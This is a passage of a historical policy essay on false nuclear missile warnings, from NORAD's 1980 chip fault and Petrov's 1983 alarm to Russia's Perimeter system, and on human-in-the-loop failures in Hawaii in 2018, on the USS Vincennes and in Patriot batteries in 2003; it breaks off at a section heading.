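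As with the rising moon in 1960, the sensors were working, so a call to a radar station would not have exposed the error. Checking with a second kind of sensor might have made matters worse, because real missiles produce both heat and radar echoes. The officers knew that launches from the Kuril Islands were not unusual, which was a reason for doubt, but only further tracking showed where these missiles would land. A translator could have helped by reporting "a launch from a known test area, destination uncertain" instead of "missiles that may hit Oregon". But SAC had reacted before the conference began, so a statement to the conference would have come too late to affect SAC's readiness.

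### May and June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages for transmission began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter. The alternate command post briefly showed a different number. The officers recognised an anomaly and took no action, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

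The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June and lasted about half an hour. The table combines Brown's timings with those in the Senate report and a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
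| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| About 25 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post in response to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
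| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's staff were suspicious and phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. There were also no explosions, as there would have been if 220 warheads had landed.

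The officers correctly concluded that there was no attack, but the procedure they used to spread that conclusion set off another reaction. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That type of conference automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. According to Budura, Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine missiles a couple of minutes later.

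This incident also shows that a translator's statement needs to reach the authorisation side directly, for example by voice, with no equipment rewriting it on the way. NORAD was responsible for assessing the warning, but its screens never showed the false missiles because its own display received data by another route. The fault arose between NORAD's analysis and the other posts' screens. If a translator at NORAD had approved messages for a computer to send, the translator could have approved a zero and the computer could still have transmitted a two.

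### The fault returns on 6 June

NORAD added software to catch a repeat of the error. To find the cause, it then ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, and it reproduced the fault at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June with the other command posts still connected. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the alternate command post's showed 2,020, and the Pentagon's showed six. The new software did not stop the messages, and SAC's crews again started their engines. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

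Seven months after test data had caused a false warning, NORAD again tested its equipment on the live system. It then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Investigators from several companies and laboratories blamed a computer chip. But in July Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

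*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists another threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably an error, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places the response below that level, as do Hart and Goldwater.

### Why the crews started their engines

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. Brown explained that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data was ambiguous. The bombers might not have survived a wait for confirmation. On both days, the crews later shut the engines down and stayed in their aircraft until the alert ended.

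Hart and Goldwater called the engine starts prudent and stressed that senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left to attack. They concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. GAO's auditors, however, wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both assessments could be true if the Soviet Union might have reacted to the alert.

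In November Brown had found the system fundamentally sound, but in June he told Carter that the new failures further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that officers who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noted that the command posts were confused for a while even after deciding that the data was false, and asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of meaningless data on their screens.

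### How much the record can tell

Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers had to meet about a possible warning.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

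Staff called some of the routine conferences about heat sources that resembled missiles, and others because they were moving or adjusting a sensor. Most did not involve alarming false warnings. Bracken's figure of about 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982 is close to the number of routine conferences in 1979 alone, so the two counts must use different definitions. NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, but its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

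Officers evaluated 147 possible threats in those 18 months, about two a week, and never took one to a missile attack conference. Even if the cases were independent and equally difficult, 147 without a failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. At about 100 evaluations a year, a 2 per cent failure rate would mean two false warnings reaching the president each year.

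The cases differed in difficulty, and they were not all independent, because one chip caused all three incidents in May and June. All of the warnings came in peacetime.

Scott Sagan has pointed out that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a serious crisis. A test and the chip failure could easily have coincided, because the Soviet test in March came less than three months before the chip failed. If they had, the sensors would have shown real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the false ones.

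The incidents are evidence of how people catch errors. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers compared NORAD's output with sensor data that had reached them by a separate route. Considering whether the apparent attack was plausible also helped in June, but in November a realistic simulation seemed plausible for a minute.

### The repairs and the confidence rule

The test facility that NORAD had been unable to get before November 1979 began operating in September 1980. It cost $16 million, was physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, and could do everything the 427M system did. GAO thought the facility should prevent a repeat of the November warning, because NORAD no longer had to test software on the live system.

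NORAD also installed software to check that each outgoing message matched what had gone into it, and it stopped sending routine line tests that looked like attack warnings with zeros in them. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were transmitting, which they previously had no way of knowing. An alarm sounded at NORAD if a message giving numbers of attacking missiles went out. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

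The most interesting repair was a new rule, described in Budura's July 1980 paper, that SAC would not change the posture of its forces until either NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning or SAC received supporting data directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater describe a looser version from that autumn, in which the duty officer had to compare the two sources "under most conditions" before alerting the bombers.

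The military added this firebreak after a failure, forty-four years before Klare and Liang proposed theirs. It applied at an earlier stage than the launch order, between a warning message and the starting of the bombers' engines. A number on a screen had been enough to send crews running to their aircraft, but the new rule required either a person's judgement or independent data to support a number from NORAD's computers.

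On both days in June, neither condition held, so the rule would have kept the engines off. It would probably not have changed SAC's reaction in March, because the sensors had detected real missiles. The second condition also let SAC change its posture on sensor data without waiting for NORAD's commander, so a false reading on a direct line from a satellite could still lead crews to start the bombers' engines. The military accepted this risk to save time. Dismissing the November 1979 warning had taken six to eight minutes, and bombers that waited that long for NORAD's opinion might not have survived a submarine attack.

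Four Air Force commands shared management of the warning system, and Hart and Goldwater also wanted one commander to take charge of it. SAC was an obvious candidate, but they recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. The two jobs would require different judgements, both at a time of "incredible tension and pressure". Everyone they asked agreed, but the senators admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question and asked for more work on whether this "intuitive conclusion" was right.

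### What auditors found afterwards

Senators Hart and Goldwater thought slow purchasing rules had left NORAD with outdated computers, but GAO found no link between those rules and the false warnings. It attributed the warnings to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. GAO saw deeper problems in the 427M system, which was about five years late. Responsibility for the system was split among several offices and eight contractors, and NORAD had to use standard military computers that were not designed to process data in real time.

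GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported to Congress that NORAD had addressed the known faults but that false events continued. Parts were becoming obsolete, software was hard to change, and modern replacements would not be ready before 1992. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alerts, which suggests that the new checks on SAC's reaction were working. Strategic Command's current missile warning instructions, summarised in Hayes (2026), still include procedures for managing errors.

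GAO also found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically. In June 1980, officers had treated disagreement between the command posts as a sign that the warning was false. But if the computers could produce different results from genuine data, a real attack might cause the same disagreement.

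## Soviet and Russian warnings, and the Perimeter system

American officers in 1979 and 1980 had to dismiss false warnings quickly because the president might have wanted to launch before any warhead landed. The Soviet Union passed large alarms up the chain of command with less human filtering, but its leaders apparently planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Almost no documents on Soviet incidents are public, so the most careful reconstruction, Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), relies mainly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews.

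### From the satellite to the preliminary command

Soviet warning satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow. Computers there processed the data and labelled any alarm by size, for example "a single target" or "a massive launch". The alarm then went to the command post of the early-warning army, to the headquarters of the Air Defence Forces and finally to the General Staff. Officers at each level could assess it. But according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, an alarm with enough signs of attack might go straight to the highest level automatically, leaving officers to judge its credibility afterwards. The satellites' designers were proud that computers made the assessment.

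The General Staff's duty officer would then set up a conference call, probably with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each had a portable terminal called a Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear briefcase". If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet system physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the links it needed to do so. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could choose not to respond, and Podvig thinks they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

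The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait. Its radars were too far back to detect missiles early, and satellites could confirm an attack but gave leaders little extra time to decide. American missiles of the 1970s were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet planners accepted heavy losses. In one document, they assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

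| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement of an alarm | Warning teams, then the NORAD commander | Computers, with officers checking the result |
| Who decides | The president alone | Almost certainly more than one leader |
| First decision | Whether to launch | Whether to issue the preliminary command |
| Launch before any explosion | A planned option | Technically possible, but apparently not the plan |

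Specialists have not always agreed on the last row. The 2001 chapter treats launch on warning as one of the two main Soviet options. Podvig's later view draws partly on a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the commission that oversaw Soviet arms programmes. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning together, which assumes that both countries had the option. Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launch on warning since 2020, though perhaps only to keep an enemy uncertain.

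The Soviet system also had a link between warning and authorisation that made it safer. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, nobody could send a launch order until the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand, so the leader could not start a war alone. Separating the two systems completely would remove this safeguard, but keeping them linked means that a false alarm could supply the signal needed for a launch order. A state could keep the safeguard and still have a person between warning and authorisation if an officer checked the warning before entering the signal manually.

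### Test data and a mistaken order

Test data also caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union, as it had in the United States. On 13 January 1978 a senior party official visited a warning radar in the Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system processed the trajectory of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm activated the launch procedure.

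In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent the Strategic Rocket Forces' command centres, about thirty of them, an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, while the others recognised the mistake and did nothing. Separating warning from authorisation could not have stopped this order, because it originated on the authorisation side. The officers' judgement is reassuring, but the system's reliability is less so, since a commander who ignores a mistaken order might also ignore a real one.

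### Stanislav Petrov and September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15. Relations with the United States were tense, and on 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. That night the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more within minutes. Petrov told the BBC, in an interview quoted by RFE/RL, that the screen in front of him "turned bright red".

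Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But they could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it didn't confirm any launch. Petrov reported to the army command post that the alarm was false. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation is that sunlight had reflected off high clouds.

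Petrov had several reasons for doubt, and they were not equally strong:

- **The satellite picture** let the crew see data that the software had not yet classified, which is what a translator needs. It came from the same satellite, so it could expose a software error but not every fault in the sensor.
- **The small number of missiles** made little sense as an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Physics Today reports that Petrov later called this the main reason. It would have been a weaker argument against a strike on the leadership or an accidental American launch.
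- **The system was new.** It had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and Petrov knew that it gave false alarms. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged Soviet warning better suited to detecting a massive attack than single launches, so a report of five missiles deserved particular suspicion.
- **The ground radars showed nothing unusual.** At first this meant little, because real missiles would not yet have come into view.

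Petrov's distrust of the system was useful because the system was unreliable. An officer working with software that had been right for years would have less reason to doubt it and might look at the picture less carefully.

Popular accounts often describe Petrov as the man who saved the world. The National Park Service, which runs a museum at a former American missile site, says that people credit his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, is more sceptical and describes the story as popular in the Western media since 1993.

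Podvig accepts Petrov's account of the night but doubts that the decision averted a war. The computer had already sent the alarm to the early-warning army, and apparently to the General Staff as well. Three more command centres could still have rejected the alarm. The General Staff received alarms fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that it was considering acting on this one. Even if everyone had believed the warning, the most serious step the leaders could have taken was to issue the preliminary command and then wait for explosions, which would not have come.

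This argument depends on Soviet leaders following the procedure, which specialists have had to reconstruct from incomplete sources. The system also allowed a launch on warning, even if nobody planned one. The military took the incident seriously enough to set up a commission that reported to the defence minister. Petrov probably reduced a risk that was already small, though nobody knows its exact size.

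Petrov could not stop the alarm from going up the chain of command. He could only send his own judgement after it, though people often cite him as proof that a human in the loop can stop a nuclear war. Under Klare and Liang's proposal, only his judgement would have reached the people who could authorise a launch. That would have given an officer in his position more influence, whether the officer was good or bad.

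### VRYAN and the odds of a surprise attack

Petrov also thought a surprise American attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had a computer model meant to assess the danger of such an attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, described it in a secret 1990 report that the US government released in 2015.

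According to the board, the model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data to score Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and thought 70 would give a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB would have considered the Soviet Union dangerously inferior.

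The score measured relative strength. It measured danger only if the United States would attack once it was strong enough, an assumption the model could not test. The Soviet military's own strategic models also assumed a first strike by NATO, according to former officials interviewed for the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

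People supplied much of the information for the wider search for signs of war. From 1981, KGB officers abroad had to look for indicators such as lights on late at government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that colleagues reported alarming information because Moscow had asked for it, though they didn't believe it themselves. Moscow could then take those reports as evidence that it had been right to ask. Having people in the process did not correct the error, because they had a reason to confirm what their superiors feared.

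There is little evidence that VRYAN's score changed any decision, and historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. But software like VRYAN could influence a nuclear decision without being connected to the missile-warning system. A leader who had watched the score fall for months might have come to think an attack more likely, and so found a false alarm easier to believe. This resembles what Shanahan calls epistemic capture, and separating missile warning from launch authorisation would not prevent it.

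### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 an American and Norwegian team launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any that had flown from Andøya before. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, heading towards the North Pole. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently generated an alarm.

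Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and may not have reached the early-warning command centre either. A better sensor would not have fixed this, because the radar had correctly detected a launch and the operators needed the notice to identify it. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "little black case" for the first time and had contacted the military commanders while they followed the missile. The Nuclear Museum in the United States calls this the only known case of a Russian leader activating the briefcase. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) reports that a former Russian diplomat also said the alarm had reached Yeltsin's briefcase.

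Podvig doubts this account. No knowledgeable person without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals came on that day, and there is some evidence that staff demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin also had a reason to exaggerate. Tsypkin (2004) explains in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* that control of the briefcase had become a symbol of political authority, and that Yeltsin's staff made a similar public fuss about it after his heart surgery in 1996.

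Estimates of the danger vary just as widely. One former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". James Woolsey, a former director of the agency, described it to Congress as "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". No account suggests that anyone issued the preliminary command, even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase. The incident is stronger evidence that a launch notice can easily go astray than that Russia came close to firing.

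### How Perimeter works

If a country waits for explosions before it retaliates, the first ones might kill everyone who can give the order. The Soviet Union's precautions against this included reserve command posts and a backup communications system called Perimeter. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, Perimeter entered service in January 1985. Its missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country for 20 to 50 minutes. Silo missiles that receive the order can launch without their crews doing anything.

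"Dead Hand" is a looser name for the whole arrangement. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a command post can order a launch without the leader only if three conditions hold:

1. The leader has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
2. Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.
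3. The command post has lost contact with the leader.

The main dispute is whether a person must then decide. An early design would have launched the command missiles automatically unless somebody sent a stop order within a set time. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the stop order might fail. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, the party official in charge of the defence industry, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy they had done so. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, said that officers in a protected command post made the final decision.

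In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to describe a huge upgrade, between 2018 and 2024, of a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals, including the purchase of more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, objects that Russia had never switched the system off, so it could not have reactivated it. A poster of the bunker unit's history supports this, since it dates the start of the unit's combat duty to 2017, before the purchases began.

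Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the bunker's control equipment, has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, a person still makes the final decision. In automatic mode, once leaders have activated the system, it can launch without a further human decision. Podvig says this capability already existed in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union never used it. Khalin's statement is evidence of what the equipment can do, but it doesn't establish which mode Russia uses.

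### Does the officer in the bunker matter?

Khodorkovsky, a Russian opposition figure in exile, thinks the difference between the modes is enormous, because a person can hesitate and recheck the information. Podvig thinks it is small, because if an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, it hardly matters whether the officer or the light's signal turns it.

The attempted coup of August 1991 gives some support to both. At 16:32 on 18 August, the officers who carried Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear terminal lost all their normal communications at his holiday home in Crimea. In testimony translated by Tsypkin, Viktor Boldyrev, the colonel in Moscow responsible for the president's link, says his staff first told him that the cause was unknown, and the next morning that a rockslide had damaged the cable. By then he had heard on the radio that a committee had taken power, and he realised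 that the rockslide explanation was false.

Gorbachev was alive and under house arrest, but a circuit that tested for contact with the leader would have registered the same silence as if he were dead. There was no danger of an automatic launch, because nobody had authorised one and there had been no explosions. Still, a person with a radio needed about 15 hours to work out what the silence meant. An officer in a sealed bunker, with explosions overhead, would have far less time and might have no information except the three conditions. That officer could not do the translator's job of interpreting the signals unless the bunker also had a way to learn what was happening outside.

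### Less pressure to launch, but an earlier decision

The best argument for a system like Perimeter is that it lets leaders wait. If they are confident that their forces will retaliate even after they are dead, they don't have to fire on a doubtful warning. A false alarm alone can't meet the system's conditions for launch, because it doesn't produce nuclear explosions. Blair's proposal for a more survivable American command system and Winnefeld's "decide under attack" are also meant to let leaders wait. Being able to wait supports the case for a firebreak, because it gives a translator more time.

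It also suggests that the firebreak may not be the most important safeguard. In Podvig's account, the decision not to rely on launch on warning did more to prevent a disaster in 1983 than the officer on duty did. A country that adopted the Soviet approach could survive a mistake by the person interpreting the warning, so it would depend less on that person than a country that kept launch on warning.

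Under this approach, leaders who fear a strike on Moscow still face a deadline, because they have to issue the preliminary command before the strike lands. The rushed decision just moves to an earlier step. They may issue the command fairly readily because it is not a launch order. If the system were in automatic mode, however, issuing it would be the last human decision before a launch, and they would be making it on a warning alone. They could avoid the rush by issuing the command at the start of a crisis, but then the forces would spend days or weeks without a major safeguard.

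Podvig therefore worries less about the bunker than about automation in assessing warnings and issuing the preliminary command. In Russia, a firebreak would need to come before that command. If it came just before the launch order, a false warning could still unlock the forces and transfer authority to a reserve command post or a machine.

The Soviet Union never explained its procedures to the United States, and most Western observers assumed that it planned to launch on warning. Russia could also secretly abandon the practice of waiting. That would be dangerous because it has so few working early-warning satellites. In December 2025 Podvig reported that only one seemed to be working, and a few days later that the others "may not be dead yet". A Russian officer might therefore have no other kind of sensor to check a radar warning against.

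## Cases in which the human link failed

Stanislav Petrov and the NORAD officers of 1979 and 1980 caught computer errors. In Hawaii in 2018, on the USS Vincennes in 1988 and in Patriot missile batteries in 2003, people passed on a machine's error or made their own. None of these three failures involved nuclear weapons. They are well known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often people fail at such work. But official inquiries recorded in detail how these people failed.

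### A drill taken for an attack

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The alert came from the warning centre of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, where staff were responsible for relaying telephoned warnings from the US military's Pacific Command to the public.

Oliveira (2018) reconstructed the morning for the state in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. During a shift change, a supervisor started a drill by phoning the centre and playing a recorded warning. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but according to MPR News (2018), it also wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert computer later reported hearing only that phrase and not recognising the caller's voice, though everyone else on duty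 had clearly heard "exercise".

In these drills, staff only pretended to sound the sirens, but they logged in to the real alert software to send a test message. A drop-down menu listed a test alert, which went only to the agency, and a missile alert, which went to the public. The officer chose the missile alert and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:06 | The drill begins |
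| 8:07 | The alert reaches phones, including those of the centre's own staff |
| 8:08 | Staff tell the head of the state's military forces that the alert is false |
| 8:09 | A supervisor tells the county authorities that there is no threat |
| 8:12 | A supervisor tells the officer to cancel the alert; the officer does not respond, and a colleague takes over the mouse |
| 8:13 | The cancellation stops the alert from reaching more phones, but sends no correction |
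| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
| 8:30 | Federal emergency officials agree that the agency may send a correction through the alert system |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The staff knew almost at once that the alert was false, but the public waited 38 minutes for a correction through the same channel. The checklist had no procedure for retracting a false alert, although the agency's planners had already noticed the need for an "all clear" message. Managers also wrongly believed that they had to consult the federal government before sending a correction.

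Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that the officer had believed the attack was real and had not just clicked the wrong line. Oliveira recommended that the confirmation box name the action, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to send a "real world" missile alert. That would stop a slip of the mouse, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would still click "yes". A second officer would probably have stopped the alert, because the others had heard the word "exercise". *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, quotes the commission's finding that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm the alert.

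The centre had run the drill successfully 26 times, but it had changed its alert software only a month before, and many staff considered their training inadequate. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Oliveira recommended a separate computer for practice, much as NORAD had set up a separate test facility after simulated missiles appeared on its live screens.

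A spoken message would protect a firebreak from faults that travel down a data link, but a listener can misunderstand it, as one did with the spoken warning in Hawaii. The checklist did not include calling Pacific Command back before alerting the public, a step that would have exposed the mistake.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system. Aegis had tracked the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, but in the last half-minute before Captain Rogers decided to fire, an operator reported that it was descending.

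The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew also knew what had happened to the frigate USS Stark the year before. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that the Stark's captain watched an Iraqi jet for an hour and decided not to fire. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first.

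A setting on one console then seemed to confirm the crew's fears. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport and queried its transponder, a radio that answers with an identifying code. But for almost 90 seconds, the operator did not move the query area to follow the airliner. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Its code, which never appeared again, matched one that Iranian F-14s used. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display.

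The crew then treated ambiguous facts as signs of an attack. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings, but its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency. It was three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, which Rogers considered unusual for an airliner. It was not emitting fighter-radar signals. Rogers held fire at 20 miles partly for that reason, but he knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

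The operator who reported that the aircraft was descending had a screen that would have shown its altitude rising. The operator repeated the reports at every opportunity and was eventually shouting. A psychiatrist and a physiologist advising Fogarty suggested that the error was due to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects or misperceives data that don't fit what they already believe. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but passed the reports on without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

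If the medical team was right, the operator's expectation of an attack also changed the evidence, so the crew in effect counted that expectation twice.

The medical explanation is only an inference, and the team reached the region after the hearings had ended. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Bode and Watts point to another possible cause. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 then went to an American aircraft preparing to land on a carrier. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the recordings showed about 380.

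Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked the ship. Fogarty's conclusions support Crist's view. He called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

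At 28 miles, Rogers asked the regional task force commander, who was not on the ship, to agree to an attack if the aircraft did not turn away. The commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. But the commander had no live data link and couldn't check whether it was an F-14, so the approval added no independent evidence of what the aircraft was.

A second source, the frigate USS Sides 18 miles away, tracked the aircraft climbing, and members of its crew were shouting that this was a commercial flight. Its captain judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because of the missing radar signals but also because of how close it would come to his own ship. He then turned his attention to another aircraft.

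### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Vincennes crew overrode correct data. In Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, accepted incorrect classifications from their software. They shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, including many that Iraq didn't have. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder's power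 supply had failed without the aircrew's knowledge.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The ministry's inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

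On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, according to FlightGlobal (2004). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, identified three main shortcomings. The encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence units did not share enough information, leaving some batteries "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more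 involvement and control.

The Patriot engagements are an example of the base-rate problem in a real war. Crews shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but Hawley calculates that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The one-in-20,000 figure is only a rough guide to the software's accuracy, because not every flight came within range of a battery.

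Hawley, who studied the accidents for the Army Research Laboratory, traced them to decisions made long before the war. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers had not fully corrected this, and training did not teach crews about it. Operators who didn't know that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile had little reason to question it. Crews also practised fixed routines more than judgement, and commanders often put inexperienced people in key positions.

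### When control becomes nominal

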